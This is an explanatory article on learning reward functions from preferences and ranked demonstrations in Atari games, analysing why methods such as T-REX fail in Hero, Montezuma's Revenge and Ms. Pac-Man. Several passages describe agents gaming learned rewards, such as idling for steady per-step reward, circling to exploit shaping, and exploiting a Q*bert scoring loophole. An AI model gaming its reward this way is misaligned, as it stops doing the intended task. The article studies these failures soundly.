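# Why learned reward functions fail in sparse-reward and multi-objective games

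## How a reward is learned from play, and which games test it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually an engineer writes a rule that rewards the program for doing its task, or, if the task is a video game, uses the game's score as the reward. But many tasks have no score, and nobody knows how to write a rule for them. For these, researchers use reward learning, in which they fit a reward function to data from people who either perform the task or judge recordings of it, and then train the program on that function.

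Atari 2600 games are a common test bed for such methods, which do well in many of the simpler games. They fail in others, notably Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where points are rare or several aims compete. A low score in one of these games may mean that the learned reward was wrong and the program became good at something other than the game. It may also mean that the reward was good enough but the program never reached the points, in which case training on the game's own score might have gone no better.

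### Agent, reward and value

The agent is the learning program. At each step it observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In an Atari game, the state is everything about the game at that moment. The agent observes a few frames of the screen and acts by moving the joystick, with or without pressing the button. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The reward is a number attached to each step. In a game, the obvious choice is the points gained in that step. Researchers also use the true score, the points the game itself awards, to judge agents trained on a different reward.

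The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. A player at the foot of a ladder with a key at the top receives no reward for standing there, but the state has a high value if the player's policy is to climb. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is estimating values from rewards that arrive later.

The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the main study of these failures, set γ to 0.99, with about 15 agent steps per second of play. A point 100 steps away, or a little under seven seconds, is then worth 0.37 of a point now, and a point 500 steps away, or about half a minute, is worth less than 0.01. The optimal policy is the one with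 the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. According to Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, early methods adjusted the reward until the demonstrations beat every other policy by as wide a margin as possible. Later maximum-entropy methods treat the demonstrator as a noisy maximiser of reward. They make the probability of a recorded game proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so games with higher total reward are more likely. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, object that both approaches look for a reward under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal, so an agent learns to play badly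 if the demonstrator did.

Preference-based reward learning only requires people to judge which of two pieces of play is better, so they don't need to play well, or at all. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the annotator watched two clips of 25 agent steps each, about 1.7 seconds, and then chose one, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare, in which case the pair was discarded. The reward function was a neural network that took the screen as input and output a single number. Training ran in a loop. The agent played 100,000 steps on the current learned reward, the annotator compared clips from that play, and the network trained on all the comparisons collected so far. After 50 million steps, the fullest version had used 6,800 comparisons, which cover less than 1% of what the agent had done. In most runs the annotator was a program that read the true score and chose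 the clip with more points. These synthetic labels require little human effort and contain no human error.

A comparison contains no number, so the method needs some way to get from choices to rewards. It uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R_A for the sum of the learned rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R_B for the same sum over clip B. Then

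P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose the network assigns 0.08 to each of the 25 steps of clip A and 0.02 to each step of clip B. The sums are 2.0 and 0.5, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. This probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, here 1.5.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

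loss = −[μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A)].

The label (μ_A, μ_B) is (1, 0) if the annotator chose A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and the correction to the difference between the sums is about 4.5 times as strong. A tie pulls the two sums together, and its loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69. From two clips without any points, the network therefore learns only that their totals should be equal.

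Annotators make mistakes, so to keep the network from fitting every one, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that one label in ten was random and replaced P in the loss with 0.9P + 0.05. The predicted probability then never drops below 0.05, so no single label can add more than about 3.0 to the loss.

The same loss works for ranked demonstrations, which are recordings of play ordered from worst to best. Brown and colleagues took a clip from each of two recordings and treated the clip from the higher-ranked recording as preferred.

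### Many rewards fit the same data

Adding 0.1 to the learned reward of every step in the example raises both sums by 2.5, so the difference stays at 1.5 and the prediction stays at 0.82. The prediction is also unchanged if one step of clip A gets the whole 2.0 and the other 24 get zero. Distinguishing this assignment from the original requires other clips that contain some of those steps but not others.

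Demonstrations rule out even fewer rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, so unranked demonstrations never exclude it. Brown and colleagues note that a single pair of recordings with unequal ranks is enough to do so. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all rewards that agree with the data the feasible set, and point out that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the true reward.

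Whether that does harm depends on what the members have in common. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger class of harmless changes, potential-based shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ add

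F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over a long stretch of play the terms cancel: the potential of each state comes in on arrival and goes out again on departure, discounted by the same amount. What remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the order of the policies cannot change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows something more about the environment.

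Klassen (2016) gives a small example without discounting in lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A cyclist on a line of states receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal on the right. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now brings 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist can gain reward indefinitely by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move to the left, the same pair of moves brings −2, as it did before the change. This is equivalent to giving the states along the line potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, made the same mistake in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards its goal but forgot to penalise driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

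The constant of 0.1 per step also fits this scheme if the game never ends, because a potential of −0.1/(1 − γ) in every state produces it. If the game can end, the final state must have potential zero, so the argument no longer holds. A positive constant then rewards the agent for staying alive, and a negative one rewards it for dying early.

Rewards with the same best policy can still differ greatly in how hard that policy is to find. If the potential of each state equals its value under the best policy, the best action in any state has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. By contrast, a game's raw score can be a correct reward but give no reward for thousands of steps. The five games test both whether the reward is correct and whether an agent can learn from it.

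Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an unlimited amount of each kind of data could reveal about the reward. Demonstrations by a perfect player fix the best actions in the states that the player visits. In other states, the reward could be almost anything that doesn't make leaving the demonstrated path look better than staying on it. Comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided that annotators compare clips of every length and err at the rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The errors carry information because people confuse two clips more often when the clips are close in worth. Labels without errors, such as synthetic ones, convey only the order of the clips and not the size of the gaps between them.

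Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these ambiguities are harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is faultless comparisons, because an agent that faces chance has to weigh a small certain gain against a large uncertain one, and so needs to know the size of each.

These theorems are reassuring in principle, but they assume unlimited data and leave open what happens when clips have a minimum and maximum length. In Atari, a reward network learns from a few thousand equally short clips of wherever the agent happened to go. Coverage, the share of important states that appear in the data, is therefore a more pressing limit than any that the theorems identify for unlimited data. If no clip shows the treasure, the network has to extrapolate its reward from the clips it has.

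### The five games

A reward is sparse if it is zero in almost every state. In a hard-exploration game, near-random play almost never reaches a reward. Playing a multi-objective game well requires balancing several aims. The five games mix these properties differently.

In Montezuma's Revenge the player steers an explorer through the rooms of an Aztec pyramid, using ladders, ropes and conveyor belts and avoiding skulls, snakes and spiders. The player scores points by collecting jewels and keys, opening doors and killing enemies. AtariProtos, a site on Atari cartridges, describes locked doors that need a key of the right colour, and a treasure room in which the explorer has a few seconds to grab jewels before he drops to the next level. The Atari 2600 version has 23 rooms, compared with 99 on other machines, according to Pixelated Arcade's *Montezuma's Revenge* page. The game is difficult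 because points are rare. The first points come from a key in the opening room, and to reach it the player must climb down, cross by a rope, descend again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up on the other side. The player loses a life after a bad fall or on touching the skull, but losing a life does not reduce the score.

In Private Eye, the player is a detective in a car that can jump. Before time runs out, he must drive through a city, recover stolen goods and clues, return each to where it belongs, and finally catch the thief and deliver him. Here too the difficulty is that points are rare, because the player has to make long drives in the right order to earn them. Someone who knows the way can earn many: the expert whose games Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations averaged 72,415 points in about 2,200 agent steps, which is less than two and a half minutes of play.

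In Hero (H.E.R.O.), the player flies down a mine shaft with a propeller on his back and tries to reach a trapped miner before his power runs out. On the way, he shoots creatures with a short laser and blows up walls with a small supply of dynamite. Creatures and walls earn small rewards from the start, so the reward is not strictly sparse, but the large reward comes with reaching the miner at the bottom. Unused dynamite and power add a bonus. Hero therefore has both difficulties in a milder form, because the large reward is far away and the player must trade off speed, safety and saving supplies. Ibarz and colleagues chose it, along with Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because agents rarely play these three games well without demonstrations.

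Ms. Pac-Man gives frequent rewards, but the player has to balance competing aims. Each dot in the maze is worth 10 points, so almost any movement earns something. Four ghosts chase the player, who loses a life on contact. Eating one of the few energy pills makes the ghosts edible for some seconds, with 200 points for the first and double for each one after it. The game is difficult because the player has to clear dots, avoid the ghosts and sometimes chase them, and the right choice among these can reverse within a second.

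Seaquest also gives points steadily. The player's submarine earns a few points for each shark or enemy submarine it shoots, and it must surface before its oxygen runs out. It also picks up divers, but earns points for them only when it surfaces with six aboard. The aims again compete, since every trip to the surface interrupts the shooting. The delayed reward for divers makes Seaquest harder than its steady scoring suggests.

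### Why the score is hidden

Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari games to study reward learning because the games have a built-in score. They used the score to measure how well the agent actually played, and to let a program stand in for the human annotator when they wanted many runs. The agent itself had to learn without the score, because otherwise the results would not apply to tasks that have none.

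Even when the points are withheld as a training signal, the game still shows them on the screen, so a reward network could fit its comparisons by watching the score counter and ignoring the play. The researchers therefore painted the counter black. They also withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, so that the agent experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the synthetic annotator counted a penalty where an ending had been. When the black patch sat slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames, as happened in one batch of runs, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

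### Four places where failure can arise

When an agent trained this way scores badly, Ibarz and colleagues consider four possible causes. One is that the reward network does not fit its labels. They check this by plotting learned reward against true score over stretches of play. If the two match perfectly, up to scale and a constant, the points fall on a straight line. The plot can only include states that some policy has reached, so it can't show whether a network that fits all its labels is badly wrong about a room that no policy has entered.

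The other possible explanation for a low score is that the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, however good that reward is. The natural control is to train the same agent on the true score. If it does no better, the learned reward is not the main obstacle.

With synthetic labels, these are the only two causes. Human annotators also make mistakes, and between 5% and 10% of the labels in these experiments were wrong. To measure the harm from these mistakes alone, the researchers corrupted synthetic labels at known rates and trained on them.

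Finally, the human may want something other than the score. In Pong, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball over winning points. The agent that learned from them sometimes let a ball go by because the restart offered an easy hit.

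## Ranked demonstrations in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man

Researchers first tried to learn Atari rewards from unranked demonstrations, and their agents scored almost nothing even in easy games. Ranking the demonstrations made the approach work in most of the games that Brown and colleagues tried in 2019. The approach still failed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, and the likely causes differ by game.

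### Reward from a discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state and action come from the demonstrations rather than the agent's own play. The agent's policy receives more reward for actions that look more like the demonstrator's. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to make finer distinctions, and training should end when it can no longer tell the two kinds of play apart.

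Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted the method to games. Their discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a neural network whose output is also the agent's reward. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator fires 80% of the time and otherwise waits, while the agent fires 20% of the time. The discriminator best distinguishes the demonstrator from the agent when f = log 0.8 for firing and log 0.2 for waiting, which makes D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 for firing and 0.2 for waiting. The agent's reward is then −0.22 for firing and −1.61 for waiting, so it learns to fire more often. If it reaches 80%, D is 0.5 for both actions and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

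Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, also trains a policy against a discriminator. It computes the reward directly from the discriminator's output, without separating out a reward function f.

Both methods need a discriminator that responds to good play and ignores everything else, which is hard to learn from a screen. An Atari observation of four stacked frames contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. With so much detail and only eight recordings, a discriminator can memorise the recordings. Tucker and colleagues checked for this by testing their discriminator on new games by the same expert. Ideally it would have rejected half of this play, but it rejected more than half. Rewards in games are also abrupt, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. And an expert may dodge an obstacle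 on either side, so a network that rates left and right equally can leave the agent wavering in the middle until it crashes.

The results were poor even in games with a single, obvious aim. In Catcher, a paddle earns a point for each falling block it touches and loses one for each block it misses. The basic version of the method scored some points, but the method came close to the expert only after Tucker and colleagues trained the discriminator on several batches of the agent's past play instead of the latest 1,024 steps. In Atari games, the basic version never did better than random play. In Enduro, an Atari car race, both scored zero. Agents trained with the improved versions learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. They scored some points, while the expert scored over 400.

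To learn much about what makes Montezuma's Revenge difficult, one needs a method that succeeds in easier games such as Enduro.

### How T-REX learns from twelve games

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), the method of Brown and colleagues, drops the discriminator and instead learns a reward that explains why some recordings are better than others. An agent trained on this reward is meant to outperform the best recording.

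To get a range of mediocre play, the researchers trained an agent on the true score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This algorithm plays with the current policy, then shifts it a little towards the actions that turned out better than expected. The researchers saved the policy after every 50 of these updates and recorded 12 full games played by the saved policies. In Seaquest they saved it every 5 updates because PPO improved quickly there. In Enduro they started at update 3,100 because PPO scored nothing for the first 3,000. They ranked the 12 games by true score, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.

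Since 66 comparisons are too few to train a network on images, T-REX cuts the recordings into clips. It picks two recordings at random and takes a clip of the same length, 50 to 100 observations, from each. The clip from the better-played recording must start at the same point or later. Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 such pairs for each game except Enduro, where short clips did not produce an agent that scored. For Enduro, they used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete recordings with most of the frames left out.

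Each pair of clips gets its label from the ranking of the full games they came from, so the preferred clip can show worse play. The network trains on the same cross-entropy loss that Ibarz and colleagues used. The researchers expected the benefit of having thousands of pairs to outweigh the harm from wrong labels.

Finally, a new PPO agent trains on the learned reward for 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play at 60 frames per second. The reward model stays fixed during this training. If the agent reaches a part of the game that none of the 12 recordings shows, nobody compares the new play with the recorded play.

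In this last step, Brown and colleagues kept the rewards on a manageable scale by passing the network's output r through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−r), which always lies between 0 and 1. This matters for the harder games. Rewards of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, so a large difference between two good states nearly disappears. Every step also earns a positive reward, so a longer game earns more even if nothing happens in it. The network learned its rewards without the sigmoid, and adding it afterward is not one of the changes that Ng and colleagues proved harmless.

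### Eight games with recordings from PPO

For comparison, the researchers trained GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the demonstrator's actions from successive frames and copies them. The T-REX scores below are the best average from three training runs, each tested on 30 games.

| Game | T-REX | GAIL | BCO | Average demonstration | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
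| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 355.5 | 568 | 686.0 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 0.28 | 13 | 14.5 | 32 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 0.28 | 8 | 39.8 | 84 |
| Hero | 0 | 0 | 2,167 | 6,742.0 | 13,235 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | −15.6 | −6 |
| Q\*bert | 32,345.8 | 0 | 150 | 627.0 | 800 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 373.3 | 600 |
| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 370.2 | 88 | 332.9 | 600 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout and Enduro, its scores come close to those of an agent trained on the true score, so the learned reward was nearly as useful as the real one in those games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, reports that the algorithm averages 274.8 in Breakout and 758.3 in Enduro after 40 million frames. The comparison is rough because that paper averages its training runs, while T-REX's scores come from the best of three.

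Hero is the exception. The agent's best run averaged zero, and Hero has no negative scores, so the agent scored no points in any of the 90 test games, not even for shooting a creature. BCO scored 2,167 from the same recordings, so they contained enough information for an agent to score.

GAIL's near-zero scores are weaker evidence against the method than they appear. Brown and colleagues had tuned it with expert demonstrations of Breakout and Pong. Because it was sensitive to poor demonstrations, they gave it ten recordings from their best saved policy. In a later paper from the same laboratory, which used a different set-up and different recordings, GAIL scored 554.0 in Seaquest and 737.5 in Q\*bert, close to the average demonstration in both.

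The rankings above came from the true score. Brown and colleagues also had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers watch the recordings in pairs and pick the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority choice was kept. It matched the true score in 58.6% of cases in Enduro, where the agent then learned almost nothing, and in 88.1% in Breakout, with the other games in between. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Hero, the workers chose correctly in 77.6% of cases and the agent averaged 2.5 points. The agent had scored zero in Hero with perfect rankings, so wrong labels cannot be the cause of the failure.

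### Five games with recordings from people

Brown and colleagues then tried T-REX on human play from *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017). Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues had collected it through a website where anyone could play Atari games in a browser. The first release held 2,367 games, about 45 hours of play, by people of very different skill. The collection later grew, and *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) reports 1,196 games of Montezuma's Revenge alone.

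For each of five video games, Brown and colleagues removed playthroughs with duplicate scores, sorted the rest and chose 12. They used the same settings as before.

| Game | Best human game | Average human game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
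| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX far outscored the players in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but its success in Video Pinball is doubtful. Kurin and colleagues found that random button presses averaged 30,368 points in that game, though their agent chose an action at every frame, which may have affected the score. An agent that scores 20,000 points with a learned reward may therefore have learned nothing.

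Much better demonstrations were available for the two games in which T-REX failed. The best player in the first release scored 27,900 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 29,311 in Ms. Pac-Man, respectively more than ten and twenty times the best scores in the demonstrations T-REX received. Using novices' games suited the aim of learning from poor demonstrations, but it meant that the reward network was trained on only a small part of each game.

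Better players alone might not have been enough. Kurin and colleagues trained agents to imitate the recordings, with the true score as an additional signal. Using only the top 5% of games instead of all the data raised the average score from 7 to 36 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 250 to 418 in Ms. Pac-Man, where random play scored 211. These agents learned only from recordings, so they had no chance to correct their mistakes. An agent with a learned reward does play the game during training, and could learn more from the same data.

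### Mazes and competing aims

Brown and colleagues offer their explanation in an appendix. They write that Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man require navigating mazes and balancing objectives such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies, and that Hero is a similar maze game with several objectives.

This remark describes what the games have in common, and none of their experiments tests it. A test would have to remove the maze or one of the aims and leave the rest of the game unchanged. The remark also doesn't show whether the learned reward or the agent failed, since a maze can cause problems for both.

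Training PPO on the true score would help to separate the two. Brown and colleagues did this for their simulated robots. In Ant, where a four-legged robot should run as far as it can, PPO covered a distance of 182 with the true reward and at most 7.3 with a learned one, so the learned reward was clearly the problem there. They report no such control for the Atari games, but other papers provide some of the missing evidence.

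The difficulty of exploration alone could explain T-REX's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018), ordinary PPO trained on the true score averages 9.0 points. The lowest nonzero score among the human games was 100, so the agent probably earned nothing in more than nine games out of ten. After 200 million steps, at least four times as many as T-REX used, PPO reaches 2,368 points in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), close to the best score in the human games T-REX learned from.

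The true score in Montezuma's Revenge is zero until the explorer reaches the key, but a learned reward need not be. The human recordings averaged 1,275 points, so they included the route to the key and beyond. If the network had rated each stretch of that route slightly above the one before, the agent would have had a signal to follow from the start. Either the network did not do this or the agent failed to follow the signal. A plot of the learned reward along the route would show which, but Brown and colleagues plot learned against true rewards only for the eight games with PPO recordings.

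Difficulty exploring is a poor explanation for T-REX's low score in Ms. Pac-Man, where the first dots lie next to the player. T-REX scores 550.7, which is above random play but below the average of the novices it learned from. PPO trained on the true score averages 2,104 in the 2018 paper and 7,041 in the 2023 one. Since the agent collects points easily when trained on the true score, the learned reward is most likely bad.

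The case is clearest in Hero, because PPO itself produced the demonstrations. If the 12 saved policies came from the first 600 updates, the last of them had trained for about 614,000 steps, based on the steps per update given in a later paper from the same laboratory. By then PPO had reached 13,235 points using the true score. The T-REX agent, trained with PPO on the learned reward for at least twenty times as long, scored nothing. PPO can evidently find points in Hero, so exploration alone cannot explain the failure.

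Competing aims do not rule out success either. In Seaquest, which has several, T-REX beat the best demonstration it was trained on. But that demonstration scored only 600 points, which a player can earn by shooting, without ever delivering six divers. The result shows that T-REX can improve on weak play in a game with several aims, but not whether it can learn to balance them.

### What the reward network could not see

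Brown and colleagues covered the score in every game, as Ibarz and colleagues had, and also covered the number of lives. In Seaquest they also hid the oxygen meter and the number of divers on board, and in Hero they hid the power level and the inventory, including the dynamite.

The best action depends on what these displays show. Surfacing with an almost empty tank saves the submarine, whereas surfacing with a full one wastes time. The reward network takes four frames as input and has no memory, so with the meter covered it must give both actions the same reward if the rest of the screen looks the same. It also can't distinguish a submarine with six divers from one with none, or, in Hero, a player using his last stick of dynamite from one with more left. Such a network can't learn to reward using supplies well, however many recordings it trains on. The agent can still learn to watch the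 oxygen meter, but only if running out of air reduces its later reward.

The masks cannot be the whole explanation. For Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, the paper lists no masks beyond those over the score and lives. In Hero, much of what earns points, such as shooting a creature or opening a wall, remains visible.

### Later looks better

The rule for pairing clips may have done more damage, because the preferred clip never starts earlier in its game than the other. If the network's input included a clock, its reward could simply be the time since the start of the game. The later clip would always have the higher total, so this reward would rank every training pair correctly despite containing no information about good play.

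Brown and colleagues introduced the rule because it gave better results than pairing clips at random. It also reduces how often the network has to compare the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one. They say it favours rewards that rise as the player makes progress. This works well in Breakout, because missing bricks show that time has passed and each one has earned points. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left, which no demonstration had shown.

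In the games where T-REX failed, progress is harder to judge from a picture. After taking the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer has to go back the way he came to reach a door, so early and late clips show him in the same places. In Ms. Pac-Man, the cleared part of the maze shows how much time has passed, but a well-timed attack on the ghosts can't be seen once they have returned. The maze also refills when the player eats the last dot, so the learned reward may collapse just as the player succeeds. Such a reset doesn't always make T-REX fail, though, since it did well in Space Invaders, where a new wave arrives once the last alien is gone.

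For Hero, Brown and colleagues plotted the learned reward of whole games against their true score and found a weaker relation than in the games where T-REX clearly outdid the demonstrations. They blame poor extrapolation and the greater complexity of the game. They also blanked out small patches of the screen to see which ones changed the predicted reward. The lowest reward went to a scene in which the player's own bomb kills him and leaves the wall standing, and the network responded to the player, the explosion and the wall. The scene with the highest reward was hard to interpret. Later researchers used recordings of human gaze to direct T-REX's reward network to the parts of the screen that players watch.

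These details suggest how an agent could score exactly zero. The sigmoid gives the agent a positive reward at every step, and the network gives little reward when a bomb goes off nearby, so an agent that hovers and does nothing collects a steady reward without risk. Its power eventually runs out, but the reward network's input does not include the power level. This explanation is a guess, because Brown and colleagues do not describe how the agent behaved in Hero. They do describe something similar in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

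### Success with a poor reward

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while enemies chase him. The learned reward predicted the true score about as poorly there as in Hero, yet T-REX had its greatest success in this game, scoring 32,345.8 points against 800 for the best demonstration. With the workers' rankings, it scored 66,082.

Brown and colleagues saw the agent repeatedly lure Coily, a snake that follows the player, into jumping off the edge of the pyramid, which earns points each time. None of the demonstrations showed this. The behavior raised both the learned reward and the true score, although the two often diverged otherwise.

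A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is correct. The score also depends on whether the agent encounters the reward's errors during its search, and whether the game happens to award points for what the agent does instead.

### The games that D-REX and Bayesian REX kept

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which does not need ranked demonstrations. D-REX first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then replaces 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the policy's actions with random ones as the policy plays. Assuming that more noise means worse play, D-REX ranks the games by their noise level and passes them to T-REX. For Atari it used 20 games at each level, 100 in all.

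They also prove a condition under which an agent with a learned reward is certain to outperform its demonstrator:

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ).

The left side is the room for improvement, which is the true discounted return of the best possible policy minus that of the demonstrations. On the right side, ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the best policy and the trained agent in how much they encounter any one feature that the reward depends on. ε_Φ can be large because the agent searched badly or because a wrong reward led it elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the error in the reward is multiplied by 200, so an error of 0.1 in a single state adds 20 to the right side. The guarantee can therefore fail if the learned reward is wrong in just one room that no demonstration enters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,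 and T-REX did well in Q\*bert without meeting it.

D-REX ran on seven of T-REX's eight Atari games. The paper reports no result for the eighth, Hero, and does not explain the omission, although its description of the masks still mentions the game's power level and inventory. It also leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man. Montezuma's Revenge would suit the method poorly, because D-REX needs a copied policy that plays much better than chance, and the imitators of Kurin and colleagues averaged at most 36 points there. If the copied policy scores almost nothing, adding noise cannot make it noticeably worse, so the noise levels would not produce a meaningful ranking.

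*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), from the same laboratory, uses T-REX's recordings but also estimates how certain the learned reward is. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to describe each observation with 64 numbers, freezes the network, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. It then draws 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that agree with the 66 rankings. Each set defines a possible reward function, and the agent trains on either their average or the most probable one. The method was tested on five games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The paper leaves out Hero, Pong and Q\*bert, the three games in which T-REX's learned reward had matched the true score poorly, and gives no reason for the selection.

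The table compares the scores. D-REX used somewhat better demonstrations than the other two, so small differences mean little. In the "constant reward" column, PPO's only reward was 1 for every step. Brown, Goo and Niekum ran this control for D-REX.

| Game | T-REX | D-REX | Constant reward | Bayesian REX (average reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 | 5,504.7 |
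| Breakout | 221.3 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 390.7 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 247.9 | 0 | 487.7 |
| Hero | 0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −2.0 | −9.5 | −5.3 | not tested |
| Q\*bert | 32,345.8 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | not tested |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 801.0 | 1 | 734.7 |
| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 1,122.5 | 624.0 | 1,118.8 |

The control, a constant reward, contains no information from the demonstrations, yet in five of these seven games it produced a higher score than the best demonstration given to T-REX. In most Atari games, an agent that survives longer also scores more. In Q\*bert, the constant reward led to a score of 17,074, and Brown, Goo and Niekum attribute D-REX's high score in that game to a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Only Enduro and Seaquest clearly required a reward containing information about the game, because the player can prolong those games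 indefinitely by doing nothing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, T-REX still scored well above the constant reward, so it had learned to do more than survive.

Both successors also had problems with idle agents, which makes the guess about Hero more plausible. Without a countermeasure, D-REX often learned a small positive reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown, Goo and Niekum solved this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below all the others. The original T-REX had no such recordings.

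The Bayesian REX paper compared four Beam Rider policies of increasing skill with one that takes no actions. The idle policy survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped, and scored zero. Its predicted return, averaged over all the sampled reward functions, was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of the other four. But the samples varied widely, and the most pessimistic 5% gave the idle policy a return of −1,557 or lower. The same cutoff for the best player was 31.5, so a cautious evaluator using this measure would have preferred the player. The agent trained with PPO on the average reward did not become idle and scored 5,504.7, apparently because PPO never discovered that idling earned a high predicted return.

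Pessimistic estimates can undervalue a skilled agent when the demonstrations are weak. In Breakout, the pessimistic estimate for an agent that scored 401 points was −370, far below the estimate for an idle one. The best demonstration had scored 32 and never reached the upper rows of bricks, so hitting those rows could still have been bad according to the rankings. The researchers corrected the evaluation by adding one game by each of the two agents, ranking the skilled one above the original 12 demonstrations and the idle one below them, and drawing new samples. The skilled agent's pessimistic estimate rose to 289, and the idle agent's average fell from 41.2 to −5.0. In Hero, T-REX froze its reward before the agent played a single game. Ibarz and colleagues instead kept collecting comparisons during training and combined them with expert demonstrations, and their agent reached about 35,000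 points.

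## Comparisons and demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye

Agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye when they learned from comparisons alone. When they also learned from expert demonstrations, they averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The demonstrations led the agents to places where they could score and provided clips worth comparing to train the reward network.

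### How the agent and the reward network train together

The agent uses Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), an algorithm that Hester and colleagues published in 2018. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Two main losses train this network. One pulls each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. The other applies only to demonstration steps and penalises the network unless its estimate for the expert's action is at least 1 higher than for any other action. The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training, while new experience gradually replaces the agent's own older experience.

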